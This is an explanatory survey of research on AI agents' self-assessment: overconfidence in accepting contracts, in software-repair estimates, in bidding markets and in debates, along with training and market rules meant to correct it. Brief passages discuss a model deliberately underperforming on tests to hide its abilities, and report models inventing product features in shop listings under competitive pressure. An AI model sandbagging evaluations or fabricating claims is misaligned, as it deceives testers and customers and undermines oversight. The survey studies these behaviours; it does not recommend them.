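Barkan and colleagues drew the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They adjusted the selection slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Nine tasks of these two kinds can form 512 sequences, and each model went through all of them. Across all the sequences, a model could therefore fulfil exactly half of the contracts, and it could not predict from its earlier results whether the next one would be easy.

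If an agent accepts a fraction *h* of the contracts it can fulfil and a fraction *f* of those it can't, its average profit per contract is

0.5 × *h* × $1 − 0.5 × *f* × $1 = $0.50 × (*h* − *f*).

The table shows this profit for four ways of choosing, and what would happen if a failure cost $3 instead.

| Contracts accepted | Average profit, failure costs $1 | Average profit, failure costs $3 |
|---|---|---|
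| All | $0 | −$1.00 |
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Only those it can fulfil | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 70% of those it can fulfil, 40% of the others | $0.15 | −$0.25 |

Even an agent that is always certain it will succeed breaks even at the actual stakes. Its absolute disadvantage is the $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 per sequence, that it could have earned with perfect self-knowledge, so the experiment measures missed gains more than losses. With a $3 penalty, the same agent would lose an average of $9 per sequence.

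The test is easier in one respect because it leaves out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. A model can therefore do well by recognising which tasks are hard for every model, without any information about how its own abilities differ from those of the others.

### Which models learned to decline

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed at about zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers, the same share that an agent with perfect self-knowledge would accept, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

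No model fully corrected its overconfidence. After failing about half the time, all of them still put their average chance of success above 50%, even though the instructions told them to treat any contract they accepted and failed as a sign of overconfidence. Overconfident agents also had the best opportunity to learn, because an agent sees the result only when it accepts a contract.

The successful models barely improved at telling which contracts they could fulfil, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not improve at all. Their profit rose because they accepted fewer contracts. For example, suppose a model estimates its chance of fulfilling each contract at either 95% or 80%. It assigns 95% to 70% of the contracts it can fulfil and to 40% of those it can't, which gives a discrimination score of 0.65. It accepts any contract it rates at 75% or more, so it accepts them all and earns nothing.

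After a few failures, the model lowers all its estimates by 10 points, to 85% and 70%. It still sorts the contracts into the same two groups, and its average estimate is still too high, at 78% when the true average is 50%. But it now declines the lower group, so it accepts 55% of the contracts and earns an average of $0.15 per contract offered. Its ability to tell the two groups apart made no difference to its profit while it accepted both.

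### Caution that offsets overconfidence

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models acted on the chances they stated. For each level of profit a model had reached, the researchers looked for the cut-off in stated chance that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. In this sense the models decided more or less rationally, but using estimates that were too high.

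A model's cut-off also indicates how much it dislikes losses. At a cut-off of *p*, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *u*(*w*) is the value the model places on a total profit of *w* dollars. If the cut-off is 75%, losing a dollar counts three times as much as gaining one. Every model turned out to be risk averse at every level of profit, though most were less so once they had lost more than $2.

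The agents were instructed to maximize profit, which requires a cut-off of 50%. A higher cut-off is a mistake by that standard, but it partly offsets the inflated estimates. This is another compensating error, with caution correcting optimism, the reverse of the case of the gambler who hated losses. The higher cut-off also explains why a small drop in confidence could greatly reduce the number of accepted contracts when many estimates lay just above it, as in the example above.

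Giving losses more weight than gains can correct for a model's overconfidence, but a fixed weight works for only one set of stakes. Suppose a model overrates every chance of success by 25 percentage points and counts a lost dollar three times as much as a gained one. If success earns $1 and failure costs $1, it accepts contracts that it rates above 75%. Their true chance is above 50%, so it chooses correctly. If failure costs $3, it should accept only contracts with a true chance above 75%, which it rates at 100%. But its cut-off rises to only 90%, so it accepts contracts with a true chance as low as 65%.

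It is less certain that the models are actually averse to losses. The instructions told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about, so some of their caution may come from following that instruction. A model would also look risk averse if it stated an 80% chance of success but acted as if the chance were 55%. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a stated chance may differ from the belief that guides the decision, though they show that the two are closely related.

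### Estimates during and after the work

An agent that has accepted too much work can still limit the damage if it notices early that a job is going badly. The third experiment tested this with ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, counting different reasoning settings separately. They worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of reported faults in real software. An agent could take up to 70 steps, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of success after each step and again after submitting its repair.

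All ten models overestimated their chances throughout. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less so. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they eventually solved and more slowly on tasks they eventually failed. This improved their discrimination at first, but as their confidence on the failed tasks caught up, their discrimination fell below its starting level. Only four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination after submitting than after the first step. Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning models to do better, but they did about as well as the others or worse.

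*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of success made before and after the work on 100 harder software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using three models from late 2025. One agent did the work, and other agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. One of these gave its estimate before the work began and could read the existing code but not run it. Another reviewed the finished repair, and a third did the same with instructions to look for bugs. The table gives the average estimates.

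| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Overestimation is more expensive on tasks like these, which agents usually fail. At the stakes of the contract experiment, GPT-5.2-Codex would lose an average of $0.30 per task if it accepted all 100, Claude Opus 4.5 would lose $0.46 and Gemini 3 Pro would lose $0.56. An agent that based its decisions only on its true average success rate would decline them all and lose nothing.

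Seeing the finished repair didn't make it easier to tell good work from bad. Discrimination was slightly better before the work for all three models (for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.62 before and 0.58 after), although 100 tasks are too few to establish such small differences. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible repair reassures the reviewer. In one case the first agent gave a 45% chance of success, because the work required an exact setting that would be hard to find without outside documentation. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking repair and put the chance at 82%, but the repair failed.

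The agents' estimates of their chances of success fell as the work went on, unlike those of the Sonnet models in the earlier study. But they fell about as much for successes as for failures. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. By then, an agent that stopped whenever its estimate was low would have abandoned successful attempts along with failing ones.

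Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by almost the same amount, so subtracting 11 or 12 points from every estimate would have worked just as well. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates for bad repairs more than those for good ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

Asking several models wouldn't have solved the problem, because before the work, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task was more likely to succeed or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

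### Models released in 2026

No one seems to have published a rerun of the contract experiment with models from 2026. The closest recent studies measure how long agents expect a job to take and whether they can recognise mistakes in finished programs.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to predict how many minutes they would need to rebuild a program from its compiled version. Claude Opus 4.8 expected to take 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 expected 72 and took 17.5. Both guessed roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, however long the work took, so their forecasts would have been little help in choosing between jobs. Three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, also mostly overestimated their times on a wider range of tasks. This is the reverse of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect work to take less time than it does. But an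 agent can overestimate how long a job will take and still be too sure of getting it right, so these forecasts don't show whether newer models overrate their chances of success.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026. Each agent received 20 programming requests in a row for the same piece of software and submitted its work on each when it judged the work complete. Depending on the model, 16% to 34% of the submissions failed hidden tests, partly because the agents were building on their own earlier mistakes.

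The same ten models then reviewed finished programs, half of them correct, without being told who had written them. They were right 53% of the time. The Claude models and three Chinese models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect programs. The GPT models were much stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Such a strict reviewer does not appear overconfident, but it would be little better at deciding which work to trust.

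Outside feedback helped more. Agents told only that a submission had failed repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests, compared with 8% to 30% for agents told nothing. But the agents never estimated their chances in advance and couldn't decline a request, so the study doesn't show whether they would choose their work better than the models of 2025 did.

### Training models to know their limits

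Training may be one source of the problem. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, point out that if a model is rewarded only for success, even an attempt that will probably fail is always better than giving up. They instead give the model 1 for a success, 0 for an error and a value *c* between the two for a safe fallback, such as admitting that it doesn't know. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above *c*.

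On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a model trained to be cautious (*c* = 0.8) gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a model with ordinary training. Its solve rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. If a right answer earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, the cautious model would make about $0.67 more per problem.

Rewarding caution can also go too far. In one test, a model could try to solve a maze or go to a safe square nearby for a reward of 0.4. Standard reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, soon produced a model that always went to the safe square. Since it never tried the maze, it had no way to learn that it could solve it. Arora and colleagues avoid this by training the model to maximise

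(1 − *c*) log *p_S* + *c* log(1 − *p_E*),

where *p_S* is its chance of success and *p_E* its chance of an error. The first logarithm makes success most valuable when it is rare. Raising *p_S* from 1% to 2% increases that term as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, so a model that almost always gives up still has a strong incentive to try.

The AIME models could work on a problem before giving up, but a contractor has to decide beforehand. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to decide, before answering, whether to take on a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger system. The researchers had each model try every problem five times to see which ones it could solve, then used the results to train its choices.

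One model learned from written examples to accept 82.4% of mathematics problems, very close to the 81.8% it could solve. But its choices about which problems to accept were right only 79.0% of the time, less often than if it had accepted them all. Reinforcement learning raised that accuracy to 87.8%. It also left the models' abilities intact, whereas models trained on bare labels, without reasoning, kept on average only about a third of their ability in mathematics and a fifth in science. Many of the labels they had learned therefore overstated what they could now do.

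In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on household tasks in a text-based game. At each step, the model stated its chance *c* of completing the whole task and received a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. A model with a 20% chance of success receives 0.84 on average if it states 20% and 0.75 if it states 50%, so it gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance.

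The typical gap between the model's stated chances of success and its actual success rates fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. Much of the improvement came from the model learning that it usually failed. But it also got better at predicting, from the first step, which tasks it would fail, and that is what a contractor needs to know. It did not clearly get better at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

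Asking models about their effort and ability instead of their confidence may help even without training. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of 12 models and 38 tasks, found that these self-reports predicted correct answers better than stated confidence did.

The three training studies used small models, so they don't establish that the same methods would work on the most capable ones. If they did, they could also help criminals and deceptive models. Barkan and colleagues note that a failed cyberattack can expose the attacker, so an agent that knows when it will fail is more useful to a criminal. Overestimation can also reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test to hide its abilities. Suppose such a model can solve 60% of the tasks but believes it can solve 90%. To score 45%, it deliberately fails half of them, but it then scores only 30%, which may be low enough to make the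 testers suspicious.

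## AI agents bidding against each other for work

In the contract experiment, every job paid the same, so overconfidence could only lead an agent to accept the wrong ones. When agents name their own prices, overconfidence also affects who gets the job. A bidder that expects few failures can ask for less, so it may win work from a rival that would have done it better, which hurts both the rival and the customer.

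The case for letting agents bid for work depends on how well they know their own abilities. Fradkin's *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)* compares a market with three simpler rules: always use a strong but expensive agent, always use a weak but cheap one, or run both and keep whatever works. Suppose ten tasks are worth €10 each if solved, and an attempt costs €4 with the strong agent and €1 with the weak one. Both agents can solve three of the tasks, only the strong one can solve another four, only the weak one can solve one, and neither can solve the last two. Each of the three rules then yields €30 after costs. If the agents know which tasks they can solve and bid only for those, each solvable task goes to the cheapest agent that can do it, nobody attempts the impossible ones, and the market yields €60 after costs.

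### One bidder and a secret price

Fradkin and Rohit Krishnan published MarketBench in April 2026 to test whether agents know enough about themselves to bid in this way. They gave six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 93 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Before trying each task, a model stated its chance of solving it in one attempt and how many tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) it expected to use.

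The researchers calculated bids from these forecasts. In their simulated market, an agent that wins a task receives a price if it succeeds, pays a penalty of $2 if it fails, and pays for its tokens either way. If its chance of success is *p* and the tokens cost *C*, the lowest price at which it expects not to lose money is

(*C* + 2(1 − *p*)) / *p*.

This is its break-even bid. The buyer has a secret maximum price (the reserve price), which is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1. If the agent's bid is lower, it gets the job and is paid the reserve price. Bidding above break-even wouldn't raise the payment, but it would lose the agent some profitable jobs. The table shows results for two of the models.

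| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, but Gemini won almost sixteen times as many auctions. Each simulated auction had only one bidder, so Gemini didn't take any from GPT-5.2. The win rates show how strongly confidence affects an agent's asking price, but not what happens when agents compete.

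On average, the six models underrated themselves, putting their chance of success at 72.7% but solving 79.0% of the tasks. These tasks were easier than the ones Kaddour and colleagues used, which may explain why the result differs from the finding that agents overestimate their chances on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81.5% of the easier tasks, after putting its chance at 76.6% on average. On the harder tasks, its success rate was over 50 points lower, but its estimate before starting was only about 13 points lower. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked for estimates in different ways, but the results resemble the pattern that Moore and Healy found in people on hard and easy quizzes.

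### What each error costs

The next table shows what an agent that solves 80.6% of its tasks would earn in this market if it stated the same chance of success for every task and tokens were free. The average profit includes the tasks it doesn't win.

| Stated chance | Bid | Auctions won | Average profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.00 | 100% | $0.015 |
| 92.9% | $0.15 | 85% | $0.065 |
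| 80.6% (accurate) | $0.48 | 52% | $0.108 |
| 68.3% | $0.93 | 7% | $0.028 |
| 63.2% | $1.16 | 0% | $0 |

An agent as overconfident as Gemini wins many more auctions than an accurate one but earns about $0.04 less per task, because the extra jobs pay too little to cover the penalties. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 63.2% never bids low enough to win. GPT-5.2 won a few auctions only because its estimates varied from task to task.

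Underconfidence costs the agent more here than overconfidence of the same size. Overrating itself by 12.3 percentage points costs the agent $0.043 per task, while underrating itself by the same amount costs it $0.080. This is because the bid depends on the penalty divided by the estimated chance of success, so it rises faster as that estimate falls. The underestimate raises the bid by $0.45, while the overestimate lowers it by only $0.33. As in the contract experiment, an underconfident agent also gets less evidence of its mistake.

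This reverses when the agent is bad at the work. An agent with a true 50% chance of success needs $2 to break even, so if it judges itself accurately, it stays out of a market where the price never exceeds $1. If it puts its chance at 70%, it bids $0.86, wins 14% of the auctions and loses about $0.077 per task on average. If it is certain of success, it wins every auction and loses $0.75 per task. An underconfident agent earns zero at worst, so it can miss out on at most the profit it would have made with accurate beliefs. In this market, that profit is zero for any agent whose true chance is below two thirds.

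The reported profits fit this picture only in part. GPT-5.2 earned about $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 if it had known in advance which tasks it could solve. But Gemini reportedly earned $0.303 per task, far more than the $0.065 in the example. To earn that much with its overall win rate, Gemini would have had to win about 99% of the auctions for tasks it could solve and only about a quarter of those for tasks it couldn't. Its forecasts were much too inaccurate for that. Their Brier skill was negative, which means they were less accurate than stating its average success rate every time. The $0.303 also conflicts with Fradkin's statement that a bidder with perfect foresight would earn several times more than any of the models, because such a bidder with Gemini's success rate would earn about $0.40 at most. The figure may depend on some detail of the simulation not visible in the averages,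 or it may be an error, so the win rates and the worked example are a safer guide.

Real agents would also have to choose their own bids, which could add errors. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) analysed 21,990 bidding plans written by language models. In sealed auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the most common plan was to bid a little below the true value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. A contractor with the same habit would ask for more than its break-even price. This could compensate for an agent's overconfidence, but it would make an underconfident agent win even less often.

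### Telling the models their record

Fradkin and Krishnan also gave each model a short card with its success rate on the other tasks and how far off its earlier estimates had been. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%. Token forecasts also improved slightly, with the typical forecast rising from about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens the model actually used.

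Total profit in the simulated auctions still fell slightly. From the card, the models could learn how good they were on average, but not which tasks they would fail. They became more like Ben, the imaginary forecaster from the first section who is right on average but states the same chance for easy and hard tasks. Fradkin concludes that a market needs discrimination as well as calibration.

### Six bidders in one market

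The researchers then let all six models compete for the same 50 tasks. Each stated a price and its chance of success, and the task went to the bidder with the highest score:

*p* × (value of a solution − price) − (1 − *p*) × penalty − expected running cost.

If the winner failed, another model could make one more attempt. The table shows how many tasks the agents solved and how many GPT-5.2 solved alone under the same conditions.

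| Who did the work | Tasks solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Winning bidders, first run | 29 |
| Winning bidders, second run | 23 |
| Winning bidders, after learning their own record | 28 |
| Models chosen by another language model | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |

Fradkin and Krishnan mainly blame Gemini for the poor second run. It won more tasks by bidding aggressively, but it often failed at them and crowded out better workers. When the researchers made bidders start from their past success rate, minus any past overconfidence, the market solved 28 tasks instead of 23. This is consistent with overconfidence being the problem. But the first two runs differed by six tasks under the same rules, and the researchers warn that chance could explain differences of this size.

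The scoring rule was supposed to discourage overconfidence by raising the penalty for failure with the bidder's stated chance of success, but it probably did little to stop an overconfident bidder from winning. Suppose a solution is worth 90 credits and two agents both ask for 30. The first has an 80% chance of success, states it accurately, and faces a penalty of 59. The second has a 60% chance, claims 95%, and faces a penalty of 65. Ignoring running costs, the first scores 36 and the second 54, so the worse agent wins. The second agent's penalty has little effect on its score because the rule multiplies it by the 5% chance of failure that the agent admits to. With the same penalty and its true 60% chance of success, it would have scored 10.

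### The winner's curse

Competition can reward overestimation even if no bidder is overconfident on average. If ten oil companies estimate the value of the same oilfield, their estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate is likely to win and pay too much. This is called the winner's curse, and it gets worse with more bidders. Suppose all agents are equally able and their estimates of their own chances are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. If the most confident agent wins, it overrates its chances by an average of 6 points when there are two bidders, 15 when there are ten and 25 when there are a hundred.

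An auction can therefore do worse than always using the best agent. Suppose one agent solves 70% of tasks and always estimates its chance of success at 70%. Another solves 60%, but estimates 80% half of the time and 40% the other half, regardless of how hard the task is. The second agent wins whenever it estimates 80%, so the auction solves only 65% of the tasks. If the second agent instead solved 80% of the tasks it rated at 80% and 40% of the others, the auction would solve 75%.

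*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) tested auctions with and without a correction for overconfidence. Its system can split a question into steps and ask each available model how confident it is that it can do a step. A calibrator, trained on questions with known answers, then replaces the stated confidence with a more realistic figure for that model and type of task. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time on such tasks would enter the auction at about 60%. In the main tests, cost was given almost no weight, so the model with the highest corrected confidence won. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or successful solutions.

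| Test | Best single model | Auction without calibration | Auction with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with pictures) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

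The auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five tests without calibration, but better on all five with it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfident models winning the bidding for steps they then got wrong. On a sixth test, which required combining facts from several texts, the auction beat a single model even without calibration, and calibration increased its lead.

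Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 90.0 and 93.3 is a single problem. On MMLU-Pro, splitting the questions into steps raised the best model's score to 70.0 without any auction. The auction scored 71.9 when the calibrator could learn from the correct answers during the test, and 70.7 when it couldn't. On SciCode, calibration only brought the auction back to the best model's level, probably because the calibrator had learned from competitive programming rather than scientific code.

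The SPIQA result is more convincing. The test was already divided into finding the right figure and reasoning about it, so better planning can't explain the gain. An auction helps little if one model is best at everything, but of the two models here, Grok was better at finding figures and Qwen at difficult reasoning. The calibrated auction gave Grok 81% of the searches and Qwen about a third of the reasoning tasks, mostly the harder ones.

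Calibration may have helped more in Agora than in MarketBench's simulated auctions because Agora's models competed with each other. Lowering all of Gemini's estimates by 12 points wouldn't change how it ranks its own tasks, but it would stop Gemini from outbidding rivals that are more likely to succeed. Agora also corrects estimates separately for each type of task, which can better distinguish the types a model is more likely to complete.

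The models in Agora earn nothing by winning, so overconfidence doesn't put them at a disadvantage. The whole loss falls on the user, who gets wrong answers.

### Reputation and market share

A market can also correct for inflated claims by tracking the results of past jobs. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, argued that agents in such markets would need to assess themselves well, because customers can't fully observe the agents' abilities. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, tested the idea in AI-Work, a simulated freelance platform.

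In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains one of its skills. Nobody can see an agent's true skill, not even the agent, but everyone can see its rating for each type of work. In most of the experiments, the simulation generates the quality of finished work from the agent's hidden skill, so the agents don't do real jobs. The platform gives each bid a score of

*q*^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4,

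where *q* is the agent's rating between 0 and 1, and adds some randomness to represent the preferences of individual clients. If an agent's rating falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it has to cut its price by 35% to keep the same score.

Agents usually receive the full price however well they do the job, so a poor result hurts them only through their rating. Recent jobs count most towards the rating, and in one of the platform's settings, each new result reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 15%. If newcomers start with a rating of 0.5, an agent whose work has always scored 0.9 has a rating of about 0.85. A single job that scores 0.3 lowers the rating to 0.77, and the agent must then ask for about 14% less to stay as competitive as before.

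Overestimating yourself affects prices differently in AI-Work than in MarketBench. In MarketBench, an agent that overrates its chance of success asks for too little, because it underestimates how often it will pay the penalty. AI-Work has no such penalty, so an agent that overrates how competitive it is will tend to ask for too much and lose the job. This second error is closer to overestimating one's worth than one's capability.

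Chiu and colleagues use the word metacognition for an agent's reasoning about the gap between its public rating and how competitive it really is. In their example, an agent rated 3.6 stars loses three bids in a row at similar prices and concludes that it is less competitive than its rating suggests. Another language model scored 1,600 records of such reasoning, taken from eight models over ten rounds at a time. Higher metacognition scores were correlated with higher earnings (0.74 after controlling for differences between the models).

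This evidence is only correlational, as Chiu and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that wins many jobs may simply have more results to reason about. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they added up to three instructions to the agents' prompts, asking them to think about their own competitiveness, their rivals and the market, or their long-term plans. Agents with all eight combinations of these instructions competed in the same ten markets.

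| Instruction | Average market share without it | Average market share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Assess your own competitiveness | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| Consider rivals and the market | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Plan over many rounds | 11.1% | 13.9% |

Self-assessment made the largest difference, though only by a small margin, and market shares varied a lot within each group. The experiment supports the claim that telling agents to assess themselves helps them compete. It doesn't show that their self-assessments became more accurate or that they had been overconfident before. Market share is also relative, so the agents couldn't all have gained if they had all received the same instructions.

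The gains don't seem to come from a better reputation either. In a separate comparison where all agents ran on GPT-5, those with all three instructions won 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% for those that only reasoned step by step. The agents with all three instructions had a slightly lower average rating (2.83 stars versus 2.97) and won at higher prices, so perhaps they chose their jobs better. A simple program that always bid for the jobs with the highest budgets had the best rating, 3.36 stars, but won only 3.2% of the market.

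Ratings may also adjust too slowly when AI agents can do many jobs at once. In AI-Work, agents with the best ratings took a larger share of the market when they could accept more jobs per round. An overconfident agent with a good rating could take on a lot of unsuitable work before its first failures lowered that rating.

### Rules that penalise inflated bids

Raising the penalty for failure discourages inflated bids from an agent that knows it is exaggerating, but it works less well on one that believes its own estimate. If the penalty in the MarketBench example rose from $2 to $4, the agent that puts its chance of success at 92.9% would still win 69% of the auctions, because it expects to pay the penalty only 7% of the time. It would lose $0.17 per task instead of earning $0.065. The buyer would at least receive more compensation, and the agent might eventually run out of money.

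Another option is to pay agents for accurate forecasts, using a rule like the one in Hathidara's training study. But the incentive weakens if the same forecast also decides who gets the job. Suppose the rule pays at most $1, and overstating its chance of success by 20 points costs an agent 4 cents on average. If the job is worth 4 cents to the agent, it will overstate its chance by up to 20 points when doing so would win it the job. A buyer who wants only agents with at least a 60% chance can allow for this by requiring a forecast of at least 80%. Agents with a chance between 60% and 80% will then claim 80%, while those below 60% would lose more by claiming 80% than the job is worth to them.

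*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that, for any payment rule of this kind, a cut-off can sort agents as well as if the buyer could see their beliefs. But because the cut-off sorts agents by what they believe, an agent with a 50% chance of success will pass if it sincerely believes its chance is 80%.

Buyers should rely on an agent's record rather than its claims when the agent may be sincerely overconfident. Fradkin suggests an auction that weights each bid by a quality score based on the agent's reputation and past results. In the example with the two agents asking for 30 credits, a buyer who knew that the second agent succeeds 60% of the time could ignore its claim of 95%.

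Such a rule must avoid punishing honest agents for ordinary bad luck. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with language models that write product listings for an online shop. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, even when told to be honest. The platform can't check the listings and only sees complaints, some of them mistaken. If it reduces a seller's rating in proportion to all complaints, it penalizes honest sellers too. Suppose that each round a rating recovers a tenth of its distance from the maximum of 100, and falls by one point for every percentage point of customers who complain. An honest seller who receives mistaken complaints from 5% of customers would end up with a rating of only 50.

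Their solution is to ignore complaints up to the level that honest sellers normally receive, and to punish the rest more severely when the seller has a high rating, since customers check trusted sellers less. They tested the rule on invented claims rather than sincere overconfidence, but a similar allowance would make sense for forecasts. An agent that gives itself a 90% chance of success on each job should fail about one in ten, so the platform should penalise it only if it fails clearly more often.

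The penalty worked best when the platform also helped the models connect it to their own behaviour. Whenever a seller's rating fell, the platform sent the seller a short note telling it to reconsider why it might have lost sales. Sellers then made up far fewer features, although those whose ratings never fell received no note and kept inventing them.

All these rules assume that an agent can't easily escape its record, as people often can't when acquaintances remember their boasts. But Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that an AI agent's owner may be able to give it a new identity. On a platform like AI-Work, if newcomers start with a rating of 0.5, an agent whose failures have reduced its rating to 0.3 could register under a new name, more than double its price and still get the same score. A deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct makes this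 less attractive, but Gatta and colleagues note that it also makes honest work more expensive.

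## Language models debating and negotiating with each other

In a debate or negotiation, unlike in bidding for work, each agent reads its rival's arguments or offers, which gives it a chance to notice that it has overrated itself. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether language models do so in debates. Studies of negotiation have mostly measured what models demand and concede rather than what they believe.

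### When both debaters expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should share a single carbon market. They ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. Both sides wrote at the same time, so a model could read its opponent's speeches from earlier rounds but not from the current one. After each speech, the model privately estimated its chance of winning. The table shows the average estimates.

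| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Both sides end above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with a stated 50% chance of winning | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| A copy, with both sides' estimates public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Only one side can win a debate, so if both sides judge the same transcript accurately, their estimated chances of winning add up to 100%. The total could still reasonably exceed 100% in a particular debate, because each side estimates its chances after seeing its own latest speech but not its opponent's. If both have just written unusually good closing speeches, both might reasonably estimate 60%. But sometimes both will have written poor ones, so accurate estimates average 50% over many debates. When different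 models debated each other, their final estimates added up to about 167% on average, and both sides ended above 50% in every debate.

The rise in confidence during the debate is also a mistake. An argument that improves one side's chances worsens the other's by the same amount, so the debate should not raise the two sides' average confidence.

Telling the models that they had exactly a 50% chance removed most of the overconfidence, but their estimates still rose by 7 points during the debates. About half of that rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which started at 36% and 43% and ended above 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini started and ended at exactly 50%. The condition with public estimates is harder to interpret because Prasad and Nguyen describe it as leaving out the statement about the 50% chance, but the prompt they reproduce includes it. If the models did read that statement, it had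 little effect on them.

One possible cause of the rise is the instructions for the speeches. The rebuttal had to contain a section headed "Why We Prevail", and the closing speech had to explain why any lost points didn't matter. Producing these one-sided arguments may have raised the models' confidence, much as the human debaters came to believe the side they had to argue. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models to also consider why the opponent could win, the models' confidence rose only from 67% to 70%, but they were still overconfident.

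In another variant, the models were told that they faced a highly skilled debater, although the opponent was another copy of the same model. After the opening speech, they still put their chances of winning at 63.9%, almost the same as when they were told that the opponent was their equal. This resembles the reference group neglect that Camerer and Lovallo described.

The wording of the question probably doesn't explain most of the models' overconfidence. Prasad and Nguyen asked for bets and told the models to think in dollars, so the numbers may not be pure probabilities. Someone with a 60% chance of winning might sensibly bet more or less than 60 dollars. But when a model's private notes contained an explicit estimate, that estimate matched the bet in roughly 80 to 90% of cases, according to another language model that compared them.

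People make a similar mistake. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, close to the models' 64% against copies of themselves. The students' estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points compared with 8 for models facing different models. Prasad and Nguyen infer that people adjust more to the circumstances of each debate. This is plausible, but some students may be more confident than others whatever the debate.

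### Whether the confident models won

The experiment shows that the models were badly calibrated, but it can't show whether more confident models won more often, so it isn't evidence that overconfidence put them at a disadvantage. Six AI judges, two copies each of three models, decided the debates between different models. The judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of these debates, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7%, for reasons that Prasad and Nguyen could not explain. The researchers therefore don't rely on the verdicts and report no comparison of confidence with wins.

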